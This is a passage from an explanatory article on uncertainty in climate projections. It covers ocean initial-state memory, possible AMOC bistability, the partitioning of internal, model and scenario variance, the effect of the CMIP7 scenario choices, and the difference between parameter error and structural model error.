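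*Effects of macro vs. micro initialization* (Deser, 2025) examines this in more detail with a more realistic model, using a 100-member NCAR ensemble that modellers designed partly for this purpose. They took four ocean states from a long simulation without human influence: one with a strong AMOC, one with a weak AMOC and two in between. From each state they started 20 runs whose initial temperatures differed by 10⁻¹⁴ of a degree. The other 20 runs began from 20 different ocean states, spaced ten years apart in the same simulation. The analysis covers ten-year averages over the first six simulated decades, 1850 to 1909, and adds 11 older runs to the group of 20 that began from different ocean states.

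In the first decade, runs that started from different ocean states had 30–80% more spread in upper-ocean temperature than runs that started from the same ocean state, across much of the Atlantic, the Arctic and the Southern Ocean. By the second decade, the difference was mostly confined to the northern North Atlantic and the Arctic, and by the third it had almost disappeared. For rainfall and air pressure, the difference was small from the beginning.

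The exception was the fourth decade, when the runs with different oceans again had 30–60% more spread in parts of the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans. The volcanoes Krakatoa and Tarawera erupted in that decade, and the response to an eruption may depend on the state of the ocean at the time. Deser offers this explanation as an untested guess.

The four groups of 20 also show how long the ocean's memory lasts. At each place the analysis calculates

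χ = variance between the four group averages / variance across all 80 runs

If the starting ocean no longer had any effect, χ would be about 0.05, because averages of 20 random runs still differ a little. In the northern North Atlantic, χ for surface temperature exceeded 0.9 in the first decade and was still about 0.3 in the fourth. The starting state's effect there lasted three to four decades at the surface and four to five in the top 500 m. A second effect appeared in the Southern Ocean about 35 years after the start and lasted another three to four decades, for unclear reasons.

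The Atlantic memory comes from dense water that forms in the north during strong winter cooling. Most of this water drifts slowly south through the interior of the ocean. As it collects west of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, it changes the slope of the sea surface. Years after the cooling, this change in slope alters the current that carries warm water north.

Earlier studies found an AMOC memory of only one or two decades, partly because most studies measure the northward flow by depth rather than by water density. When Deser's team measured it by depth, its memory near 45° north dropped from about four decades to one. Measuring by density separates two currents that largely cancel out when the flow is measured by depth.

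Even if the starting state still has an effect after four decades, that does not mean it allows a useful forecast that far ahead. Perfect knowledge of the starting ocean would narrow the spread by only 16% if χ is 0.3, and by 68% if χ is 0.9. The four states also came from a large, slow swing of the AMOC, so they differ more from one another than typical states would. A real forecast also needs measurements of the deep ocean and a model whose AMOC behaves like the real one.

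As long as all the runs in an ensemble still share the effects of one starting ocean state, their average contains those effects as well as the forced response. Deser therefore recommends starting the runs several decades before the period of interest, from different ocean states.

### When the starting state may decide the outcome

The effects of the starting state described so far fade, though slowly. They would not fade if the AMOC had two stable states, one strong and one weak, as Lorenz's intransitive systems do. In 1961, the oceanographer Henry Stommel described how this could happen. Cold water in the north is dense and sinks, which drives the circulation. Rain and melting ice oppose it by making the northern water fresher and lighter. But the circulation also brings salt from the south, so a strong circulation maintains itself, while a weak one lets the north become even fresher,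 which keeps the circulation weak.

A simplified version of his model has a single variable S, the difference in salinity between south and north. With the temperature difference fixed at 1, the strength of the circulation is 1 − S. Some invented constants give

dS/dt = 1.2 − S − 4|1 − S|S

where the terms stand for rain and evaporation, mixing, and salt carried by the circulation. If S starts at 0.90, it changes at a rate of −0.06 and keeps falling to 0.32, where the circulation is strong. If S starts at 0.95, the rate is +0.06, and S rises to 1.04, where the circulation has almost stopped and runs slightly backwards. The forcing is the same in both cases.

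Here the boundary between the two outcomes is a single point, at about 0.93, and better measurements would soon show on which side the ocean lies. Chaotic weather makes this much harder. Mehling, Börner and Lucarini (2023), in *Limits to predictability of the asymptotic state*, coupled Stommel's ocean to a three-variable atmosphere by Lorenz. Near the boundary, starting states that lead to a strong AMOC and states that lead to a weak one are finely mixed. If ε is the error in the starting state, the share f of nearby states with an uncertain outcome follows

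f ∝ ε^α

For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain region. Mehling and colleagues estimated α at 0.001 to 0.003, which means halving the error shrinks the region by only 0.1–0.2%. A direct count gave somewhat larger values, often around 0.01. At 0.01, halving the region would still require measurements about 10^30 times as precise. Far from the boundary, the outcome is easy to predict.

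That model has five equations. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (Börner, Mehling and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger one, with a three-dimensional atmosphere and ocean and about 100,000 variables, still far fewer than a full climate model. At 360 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the level of 1995, the model's AMOC is stable in either a strong or a weak state. Börner and colleagues ran the model ten times under each of three scenarios. With low emissions, the AMOC stayed strong. With high emissions, it collapsed in the North Atlantic in every run, starting after 2100. Under the middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, some runs kept a strong AMOC and others lost it, which made global temperature differ by up to 1 °C between runs.

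At a constant 460 parts per million, the strong state no longer seems to be stable, but it can take thousands of years to disappear. Of 11 runs from similar starts, some collapsed after 400 to 500 years and others after more than 6,000, while two had not collapsed after 7,000. Börner and colleagues do not regard these runs as projections. The model simplifies sea ice and the sinking of dense water, and the experiments include only carbon dioxide forcing.

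Evidence from full climate models is thinner. *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* reports ten runs of a NASA model under SSP2-4.5. After 400 years, eight had a strong AMOC and two a weak one. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) describe this as the first such split in a model of this class, and attribute it to chance variations in sea ice combined with feedbacks in the northern Atlantic. Many earlier experiments added fresh water to force a collapse, but these runs did not. Ten runs is a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true probability of a weak AMOC anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Börner and colleagues also note that a run whose AMOC was still weak in 2500 eventually recovered, so the split may be very long-lasting rather than permanent.

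A second full model, NCAR's Community Earth System Model, gives partial support. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites work with this model in which a weak AMOC state can coexist with the strong one. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) reports that, in the same model, forcing that increases fast enough can collapse the AMOC without crossing any critical level of carbon dioxide or warming. Large ensembles of such collapses would show how often the outcome depends on chance, but according to *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), they still require too much computation in comprehensive models. The claim that the starting state can determine the AMOC's long-term fate therefore rests mainly on simple and intermediate models, with one suggestive case from a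 full model.

Runs can also diverge widely without two permanent states. *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate* reports that the spread of surface temperature in the northern North Atlantic more than doubles by the middle of this century in the 100-member NCAR ensemble. According to NOAA, the likely cause is random differences in the atmosphere that the ocean and sea ice then amplify. Whether such a departure would last for 50 years or forever makes little practical difference to anyone planning for 2050 in northwestern Europe.

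### What one observed trend can tell a planner

The observed climate is like a single ensemble member. Its trend is the sum of a forced response and internal variability, and observations alone do not show how large each part is.

North American winters warmed everywhere between 1963 and 2012, by more than 4 °C in northwestern Canada and by less than 1 °C in the western United States. In the NCAR ensemble of 30 runs, the forced warming over the same years was 2–3 °C along the Arctic coast and about 0.5–1.5 °C farther south. Warming patterns differed widely between individual runs, with some resembling the observed pattern and others nearly its opposite. Deser and colleagues estimated how much of the observed warming came from chance changes in the winds by finding months with similar pressure patterns and checking how warm they had been. They attributed about a third of the continent's warming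 to these chance changes, and more than half in parts of Canada and the United States. The estimate relies on the model to determine how much of the wind change was forced.

Suppose a town's winters have warmed by 0.5 °C in 50 years, and an ensemble suggests that chance trends there have a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. The observed trend is then compatible with a forced response from −0.7 to 1.7 °C, so it does not show that the town is sheltered from climate change. Similarly, if another town has warmed by 2 °C, that alone is not enough reason to expect another 2 °C there.

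A forecast that extends the observed trend includes chance variations from both the past and the future. If the forced warming is the same in both periods and the chance variations are independent, the typical error is √2 × 0.6 °C, or about 0.85 °C. Using the forced response from a large ensemble instead leaves an error of 0.6 °C, plus the model's own error. A planner should therefore take the middle of the range from the forced response, preferably in several models, and base the width at least partly on the differences between runs. The observed trend is more useful for checking whether the models' ranges are plausible.

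Short pauses in warming deserve even less weight. In Hawkins and colleagues' runs, about 8% of ten-year periods had a global cooling trend, even though carbon dioxide rose quickly throughout. Warming after these pauses was faster than usual on average.

Planners in much of the United States have to prepare for rainfall to either increase or decrease. Trends that arise by chance also tend to cover large regions, so when a water company's reservoirs are running low, its neighbours may have no water to sell.

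## Which source of uncertainty dominates at which horizon

Chance variations in a region's climate are roughly as large in the 2080s as in the 2030s. Over the same decades, the warming that models simulate diverges, and the warming under different emissions scenarios, which is nearly the same at first, comes to differ by whole degrees. The main source of uncertainty in a projection therefore changes with its horizon. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) introduced a method for measuring this change that researchers still use.

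### Splitting the variance

Hawkins and Sutton took 15 climate models and one run of each under three emissions scenarios, which made 45 runs. They measured uncertainty as variance, the square of the standard deviation, and split the total T into three terms:

T = M + I + S

M stands for differences between models, I for internal variability and S for differences between scenarios. The variances of independent sources add up, so two independent sources with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 °C have a combined standard deviation of 0.5 °C, not 0.7 °C.

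With one run per model and scenario, they could not find the forced response by averaging. They fitted a smooth curve to each run from 1950 to 2099 instead, a fourth-order polynomial, and treated the curve as the forced response. The three terms follow from the curves:

- I is the variance of the runs' departures from their own curves, averaged over the models. Hawkins and Sutton assumed that it stays constant over time.
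- M is the variance between the models' curves under one scenario, averaged over the three scenarios.
- S is the variance between three averages, each of which combines all the models' curves under one scenario.

They also gave more weight to models that reproduced past warming well. Observed warming in 2000 was 0.25 °C above the 1971–2000 average, and each model's weight was 1 divided by the sum of 0.25 and the model's error. A model with no error got a weight of 4, and one that was off by 0.1 °C got 2.9. The weights made little difference to the results.

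Hawkins and Sutton checked their estimate of internal variability (I) against long simulations with constant forcing, which need no fitted curve. The year-to-year standard deviation of global temperature in these simulations was 0.12 °C, the same as the estimate from the curves, but individual models ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 °C.

### Absolute and relative uncertainty

Some invented inputs show how the terms behave. Let t be the number of years ahead, and suppose that

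I = 0.01 °C², M = (0.008t)² °C², S = (0.0002t²)² °C²

and that the average projection warms by 0.02t °C. Internal variability then has a constant standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Differences between models grow in proportion to time, and differences between scenarios grow with its square, because emissions diverge gradually and the warming depends on their accumulated total. The last column divides half the width of the 90% range, 1.645 standard deviations, by the warming.

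| Years ahead | Warming | Total standard deviation | Internal | Model | Scenario | Half-range ÷ warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 °C | 0.13 °C | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.4 °C | 0.20 °C | 24% | 61% | 15% | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.8 °C | 0.46 °C | 5% | 48% | 48% | 0.95 |
| 80 | 1.6 °C | 1.43 °C | under 1% | 20% | 80% | 1.47 |

Internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty for the first 12 years, differences between models are the largest from then until year 40, and differences between scenarios are the largest after that. Internal variability stays constant, but its share of the total uncertainty drops from 60% to under 1% because the total grows. A farmer in year 80 faces the same chance swings as a farmer in year 10, but the average around which they occur is much less certain.

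The total standard deviation rises throughout, but the last column falls and then rises again. Dividing T by the square of the warming shows why:

25/t² + 0.16 + t²/10,000

As a fraction of the warming, the internal term shrinks over time, the model term stays the same because disagreement between models grows at the same rate as the warming, and the scenario term keeps growing. Their sum is smallest after about 22 years, when the half-range is 0.84 times the warming. At that horizon the projection is clearest about whether and roughly how fast the climate is warming. The temperature itself is easier to predict at ten years, when the absolute range is narrower. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs the absolute range.

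In real climate models, Hawkins and Sutton found that relative uncertainty was lowest about 40 years ahead for global temperature and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. Across the regions they examined, this minimum came between roughly 30 and 80 years ahead. Small regions reach it later because their internal variability is larger. In the invented example, doubling the standard deviation of internal variability to 0.2 °C moves the minimum from 22 years to 32.

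The dip also depends on the baseline. The 40-year figure is for warming since 2000, which starts from zero, so at first any uncertainty is very large relative to the warming. If warming is measured from the 1971–2000 average instead, some has already happened by 2000 and the dip is shallower. Hawkins and Sutton thought this second baseline more useful to planners, who usually compare the future with the recent past rather than with a single year.

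### How much of the uncertainty science could remove

Scenarios contributed very little to the uncertainty in regional or global temperature during the first 30 years or so. Hawkins and Sutton therefore argued that most of the uncertainty about the next few decades comes from sources that better science might reduce.

For the first decade, internal variability made up 40–60% of the variance in most regions. Cutting that contribution by a fifth would reduce the total variance by 8–12%, but would narrow the range by only 4–6%, because the width of the range is proportional to the square root of the variance. Only forecasts that start from the observed state of the ocean can achieve this reduction, and only for about a decade.

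Better models could reduce uncertainty at every horizon. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged that estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, had narrowed little since 1990. But they argued that warming over the next few decades depends less on climate sensitivity, that regional projections involve many other processes that modellers could represent better, and that there was no evidence that research had reached a limit. They also accepted that adding a process missing from earlier models sometimes widens the range. So far the record favours those who doubt that better models will narrow it. In 2020, Lehner and colleagues found that projections of global warming differed more among the newest models than among the previous generation.

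Much of that increase came from a few models with high climate sensitivity. Models that had warmed fast since 1981 also tended to warm fast later in the century, so Lehner and colleagues gave less weight to those whose past warming differed from the observations. This weighting narrowed the spread of the newer set more than that of the older one and brought the two closer together. Observations of past warming can therefore reduce model uncertainty even when the models do not converge.

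### Checking the method with large ensembles

The fitted curve is the weak point of the 2009 method. If a run by chance has several cold decades early and warm ones late, the curve bends to follow them, and the method counts that internal variability as part of the model's response. As a result, runs of the same model can appear to come from different models that disagree.

Lehner and colleagues measured the error with seven large ensembles of 16 to 100 runs, each from a different model. They took one ensemble at a time, pretended that every run came from a different model, and fitted the curves. The true value of M is zero in this test, so whatever the method reports is error. Its share of the total uncertainty varied widely:

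- For global temperature, it peaked at about 10% around 2020, or 8–20% depending on the ensemble, and fell below 5% by 2040.
- For global rainfall, it peaked at about 25% in the 2020s.
- For the temperature of the British Isles, it peaked at between 10% and 50%.
- For summer rainfall in the Sahel, it remained large throughout the century.

Large ensembles make the curve unnecessary. M is then the variance between the ensembles' averages, and I is the variance between the runs within each ensemble. For global temperature, this method gave almost the same split as the old one applied to 28 models from CMIP5, the generation behind the IPCC's 2013 report. Internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty at first, model differences were the largest for much of the first half of the century, and scenarios became the largest around mid-century. The old method does well here partly because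 chance errors in the curves matter less when there are many models.

Projections for individual places are less certain than those for the global average. The next table shows each source's share of the uncertainty in temperature in CMIP6, the generation after CMIP5, averaged over grid boxes 2.5 degrees wide. Lehner and colleagues calculated these shares with fitted curves, so some of the share attributed to models, especially in the first decade, is internal variability.

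| Decade | Internal | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–24 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–54 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–94 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

In the same calculation for CMIP5, scenarios account for 65% of the variance in the middle decade, compared with 26% for CMIP6. The CMIP6 share is smaller because its models disagree more and its scenarios start later. CMIP5 runs followed observed forcing until 2005 and CMIP6 runs until 2014, so the CMIP6 scenarios had nine fewer years to diverge. The decade in which scenarios become the largest source of uncertainty therefore depends on the set of models and the scenarios' starting date.

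### Rainfall

Uncertainty about local rainfall changes over time differently from uncertainty about temperature. Internal variability dominates almost everywhere in the first decade and is still important in the fourth, particularly outside the tropics. Model differences eventually dominate in the tropics, the North Atlantic and the Arctic. In most places, the choice of scenario adds little to the uncertainty at any time this century. Near Seattle, internal variability accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty about winter precipitation at the end of the century.

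Emissions can affect rain even when the scenario share of uncertainty is small. A small share means that the average difference between scenarios is small compared with chance variations and with disagreement between models, some of which simulate more rain and some less for the same place.

Fitted curves are most misleading for local rainfall. Model differences account for 59% of the uncertainty in the fourth decade when estimated with fitted curves, but 34% when estimated with large ensembles. A reader who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that better models would remove most of the uncertainty, when much of the apparent disagreement between models is due to chance.

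Even with large ensembles, the size of internal variability (I) remains uncertain because models differ in how variable their climates are. For Sahel summer rain in the first half of the century, its share of total uncertainty ranges from about 40% to 80%, depending on the model used to estimate it. Internal variability can also change as the climate changes, contrary to what was assumed in 2009. Lehner and colleagues found no clear change for global temperature, but year-to-year variations in summer temperature increase in parts of Europe, and decadal variations in the Southern Ocean shrink, possibly because there is less sea ice.

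Many studies still use only one run per model. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections* (2026) compares 31 combinations of global and regional models with a single run each, so the shares of uncertainty it assigns to the models include some internal variability. Averaging over ten years reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) cites results in which internal variability can account for at least half of the spread between models, though this share varies widely by region.

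### When the sources interact

Adding M, I and S assumes that they are independent, and they are not. A model that responds strongly to greenhouse gases differs more from the others under high emissions than under low ones. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that two models simulate the following warming:

| | Low emissions | High emissions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
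| Model B | 2 °C | 6 °C | 4 °C |
| Average | 1.5 °C | 4.5 °C | 3 °C |

If the effects simply added up, model A would always be 1 °C below the average for the scenario. Under low emissions it would then warm by 0.5 °C, but it warms by 1 °C. The 0.5 °C difference is the interaction, which has the same size in all four cells but varies in sign. The total variance is 3.5 °C², of which 1 comes from the models, 2.25 from the scenarios and 0.25 from the interaction.

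Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, applied this calculation, known as analysis of variance, to climate models. They write each simulated temperature as

x = μ + α(model) + β(scenario) + γ(model, scenario) + ε

where μ is the overall average, α and β are the average effects of the model and the scenario, γ is the interaction and ε is the departure of one run from the others with the same model and scenario. The variances of the last four terms add up exactly to the total. The method needs no fitted curve and does not assume that internal variability stays constant, but it does need at least two runs for every combination. Only seven models had those, which gave 42 runs.

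The interaction levelled off at only about 5% of the variance in global temperature after two decades, but by the end of the century it exceeded internal variability, which stayed roughly constant. One American model showed the interaction by being relatively cool under the lowest scenario and relatively warm under the highest. Scenarios again dominated after 2050. Yip and colleagues also showed that the 2009 method had included the interaction in M. In the example above, the variance between the models is 0.25 under low emissions and 2.25 under high emissions, and the average of 1.25 equals the 1 from the models plus the 0.25 from the interaction. The objection is therefore correct but changes little for global temperature.

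### Models are not a random sample

Variance describes the spread of the available models. It would indicate how wrong the models may be only if they resembled random draws from all credible models. They don't, because modelling centres share ideas and code, and nobody chose the set to cover every possibility. Yip and colleagues therefore treat the models and scenarios as a fixed list and make no claim about any wider population. Hawkins and Sutton thought each of their three estimates was probably a lower limit, and pointed out that they had measured how much predictions differ from one another, not from what happens.

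*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models of the atmosphere with five physical ones over 1979–2014, with sea temperatures supplied to all of them. For monthly temperature over land, the variance between models was 0.73 °C² in the AI set and 2.18 °C² in the physical set. The AI models probably agreed more closely because developers had trained them all to reproduce the same reanalysis, ERA5. Their close agreement about the past was a poor guide to their agreement about a warmer world: when the sea was 2 °C warmer than in the training data, the variance between them roughly doubled, and one of the five cooled across much of the world's land.

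The physical models' spread was too wide compared with ERA5, and it was further off than the AI models' spread, which was too narrow.

Having only a few runs per model also inflates the apparent disagreement between models, but statisticians can correct this error. If two models have the same forced response and their runs have an internal variance of 0.04 °C², averages of five runs still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.04/5, or 0.008 °C². A simple calculation includes this chance variation in the disagreement between models. A random-effects model, which treats the models as draws from a larger population, estimates the leftover noise and subtracts it. Landsberg and colleagues found that the correction reduced the model term in both sets but did not change the comparison.

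### How the choice of scenarios changes the range

The scenarios have no probabilities, so the usual calculation of scenario uncertainty (S) weights them equally, and its result depends on which scenarios the designers included.

The new scenarios for CMIP7 show how much. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them and their predecessors through one simple climate model, with 841 sets of parameter values that match the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. For the previous set, the central estimates of warming by 2100 range from 1.5 to 4.7 °C. For the new one they range from 1.6 to 3.3 °C. These are four of the seven new scenarios:

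| Scenario | Central estimate for 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |
| Low | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| Medium (current policies continue) | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| High | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

The variance between the central estimates of all seven scenarios is 0.39 °C². Adding the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, as an eighth would raise it to about 0.9 °C². If each scenario's range follows a normal curve, differences between scenarios account for about 62% of the total variance without SSP5-8.5 and about three-quarters with it. Leaving out SSP5-8.5 lowers the top of the whole range from 6.2 to 4.4 °C, but it does not change the climate projected under any one scenario.

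The average over the scenarios is just as arbitrary. Three of the seven scenarios explore the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, and all three end between 1.6 and 1.8 °C. Dropping the two higher ones would raise the overall average from 2.3 to 2.6 °C.

Part of the narrowing reflects progress in cutting emissions, which Hausfather estimates probably explains about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the present course. The rest comes from dropping a scenario that was never very likely. So neither climate policy nor a better understanding of the climate's response explains the whole reduction.

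Dropping the top scenario also delays some outcomes without ruling them out, and a range that stops at 2100 omits the later warming. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, warming in the new high scenario reaches the old one's 2100 level around 2150. In Hausfather's runs of the new scenario, about 60% of the parameter sets pass 4 °C by 2150, and roughly 20% pass 5 °C.

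CMIP7 also changes what M includes. Models in earlier rounds received a fixed path of carbon dioxide concentrations for each scenario. Most new runs will start from emissions, and the models will calculate how much carbon the oceans and land absorb. Disagreement about this absorption, which Hawkins and Sutton had listed among their omissions, will count towards M. The range for a single scenario may therefore widen even if the models agree just as well on everything else. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling centres to repeat at least one scenario with a fixed concentration path, to show how much of the spread comes from the carbon cycle. They also encourage at least five runs per scenario, which would help researchers separate M from I with less reliance on fitted curves.

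The first CMIP7 results were only just arriving in mid-November 2026, when the European modelling project EERIE held an online session, *All things CMIP7* (2026), on data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. Once results from enough models are available, researchers can repeat the split between sources of uncertainty, but if the scenario share is smaller than in CMIP6, that will be partly because the list of scenarios has changed. Planners can avoid this problem by reading the range for each scenario separately. The ranges for the medium and high scenarios in 2100 overlap from 2.6 to 3.9 °C, so a city that prepares only for the central estimate of the high scenario could still face more warming than that if current policies continue.

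## What errors in the model do to the probabilities

Even for a single scenario, the projected range comes from models whose equations simplify the real climate, and it leaves out any error that all the models share. The size of the resulting error in the probabilities depends partly on whether the models have a wrong number in their equations or the wrong equations.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

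A parameter is a fixed number in a model's equations, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Parameter error means the equations have the right form but contain a wrong number. Structural model error means their form is wrong, so no choice of numbers gives the right behaviour.

Suppose a quantity grows as t², so that it is 1, 4, 9 and 16 at times 1 to 4. A modeller who assumes y = at² needs only one good measurement to find a. If the modeller assumes y = at instead, the best fit to the first two measurements is a = 1.8, which predicts 7.2 at time 4 instead of 16. Measuring the early values more precisely would make the estimate of a more precise but would not improve the prediction. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a model with structural error has no true parameter values.

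Climate models have both kinds of error. Modellers must choose values for hundreds of parameters, and they set many of them by tuning, which means adjusting the values until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. Tuning can hide a structural error, because a wrong value may make up for a missing process in today's climate but not in a warmer one.

Small parameter errors alone can matter a great deal. In *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*, de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) tested this with a five-variable toy climate model, which couples Stommel's ocean model to a simple atmosphere model by Lorenz. They increased the forcing steadily for a century. In one ensemble of 1,001 runs, the starting states differed by about 1%. In other ensembles of the same size, every run began from the same state, but each run's parameters were drawn at random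 with a standard deviation of 1% of their usual values.

Varying only two parameters spread the runs about as widely as varying their starting states. With 14 parameters varied at once, the standard deviation of the ocean's temperature contrast peaked at more than 4.5 times that of the starting-state ensemble. For 30-year averages of the westerly wind, it was more than 3.5 times as large. By year 120, about 20% of the runs lay more than three standard deviations from the mean of the starting-state ensemble, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution.

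Most of the extra spread came from one parameter that the researchers had at first overlooked, the reference temperature difference between land and sea. Some other parameters had little effect. Doubling or halving the strength of one link between ocean and atmosphere changed the results only slightly. But a one-eighth change in a parameter for how the wind displaces weather systems transformed the ocean's behaviour.

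These multiples do not apply to full climate models. The toy model has more parameters than variables, while a full model has millions of variables, and 1% is an arbitrary size for an error. But modelling centres can usually vary only a few parameters, which they choose by judgement, and the experiment shows how an ensemble can look complete while omitting the parameter that matters most.

### Why the range of warming is lopsided

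The parameters that control feedbacks matter most for global warming. A feedback is a change caused by warming that then increases or reduces the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, and their feedback is the least certain.

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C without feedbacks. Call this ΔT₀, and let f be the further warming that each degree of warming causes through feedbacks. With f at 0.65, the first 1.2 °C causes another 0.78 °C, which causes another 0.51 °C, and so on. The sum of the series is

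ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f)

or 3.4 °C. Now suppose that f is uncertain, with a normal curve around 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values that the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used in 2007:

| Position on the curve for f | f | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.436 | 2.1 °C |
| One standard deviation below | 0.52 | 2.5 °C |
| Middle | 0.65 | 3.4 °C |
| One standard deviation above | 0.78 | 5.5 °C |
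| 95th percentile | 0.864 | 8.8 °C |

An error of 0.13 in the feedback factor f lowers the warming by 0.9 °C in one direction and raises it by 2 °C in the other. The closer f is to 1, the more an error of a given size changes the warming. A symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a range of warming with a long upper tail.

Much of that tail depends on the assumption that f follows a symmetric curve. The curve in the table gives a 0.4% chance that f is 1 or more, in which case the series has no finite sum and warming would keep causing more warming without limit. The Earth has been much warmer than today and has cooled again, which is a reason to give such values no weight. The physics also doesn't require the errors in f to be symmetric. If researchers knew the warming itself to be 3.4 °C, give or take 1 °C, f would lie between 0.50 and 0.73, with the longer tail on the low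 side.

Estimates from observed warming are also lopsided, for a different reason. They use

S = F₂ × ΔT/(F − N)

where S is the climate sensitivity, F₂ the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, ΔT the warming so far, F the forcing so far and N the heat that still flows into the oceans. In round numbers, F₂ is 3.9 watts per square metre, ΔT is 1 °C and N is 0.6. If F is 2.2, the sensitivity is 2.4 °C. If F is off by 0.6 in either direction, the sensitivity is 1.8 or 3.9 °C. F is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have reflected. A long upper tail is therefore a real feature of some of the evidence, but its length depends on which quantity researchers take to be symmetric.

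### Several lines of evidence

Researchers shorten the tail by combining three kinds of evidence: studies of clouds and other processes that estimate each feedback separately, warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates such as the last ice age. A sensitivity of 6 °C might be somewhat compatible with each kind of evidence alone, but it is less likely given all three together.

Each number in the following invented example measures how well a sensitivity fits the evidence, relative to the best-fitting one. The five sensitivities start out equally likely, and multiplying across a row gives the combined support.

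| Sensitivity | Processes | Observed warming | Past climates | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 14% |
| 3 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 4 °C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 23% |
| 5 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 4% |
| 6 °C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 1% |

The chance of 5 °C or more would be 26% on the evidence from processes alone, but all three lines of evidence together cut it to 5%. Combining them by multiplication is valid only if their errors are independent. If the same climate model supplied a correction to two of them, part of the evidence would count twice and the range would be too narrow.

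In its 2021 report, the IPCC used this kind of reasoning to give a best estimate of 3 °C, with a probability of at least two thirds that the value lies between 2.5 and 4 °C and at least 90% that it lies between 2 and 5 °C. The report did not rule out values above 5 °C. Eight years earlier, the IPCC's two-thirds range had been 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

The newest climate models had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and several were well above the range that other evidence supported. The IPCC therefore stopped taking its range of future global warming directly from the models' spread. It combined the model runs with observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity, which reduced the influence of models that warm too much. For regional changes, it often sorted results by the level of global warming instead of by date, because a model that reaches 2 °C too early may still simulate plausible rainfall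 in a world that is 2 °C warmer.

Some researchers think this method has removed models that may be right. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the sensitivity is about 4.5 °C and that the IPCC had underestimated the cooling from aerosols. An invented example shows how the two claims are linked. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 3.3 watts per square metre. If aerosols have removed 1.3, a response of 0.6 °C per watt explains 1.2 °C of warming. If they have removed 1.8, the response must be 0.8 °C per watt to explain the same warming. Both combinations fit the past equally well, but in a cleaner future with 5 watts from greenhouse gases and only 0.5 removed by aerosols, the first gives 2.7 °C of warming and the second 3.6 °C.

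Hansen's group relied partly on the rapid warming after 2020, when new rules cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Most other estimates of the effect of those rules are several times smaller than theirs, and a few hot years also reflect El Niño and other internal variability. The evidence from the last ice age is also disputed. Vincent Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that accounting for where the ice-age oceans cooled most lowers the upper end of the sensitivity range, and they gave a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. But Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce how fast the Earth's heat gain has grown since 2001, as measured by satellites. That is evidence against the lowest values, but it does not point specifically to 4.5 °C.

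### Two rules for a fish pond

In all these calculations, better evidence about parameters and feedbacks improves the probabilities. A group of philosophers and scientists, many of them at the London School of Economics, has argued that structural error can make this approach fail. They call the problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect in chaos theory. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe it as sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure. A model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones and still give results that are far off.

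Frigg and colleagues demonstrate the effect with fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice modeller predicts the next week's value with the logistic map,

q = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule contains a small extra term. With the size that Frigg and colleagues gave it, the rule simplifies to

next r = q − 0.02q(1 − q)

so the two never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Here are both, starting from exactly the same 0.3:

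| Week | Apprentice's model | True pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 |

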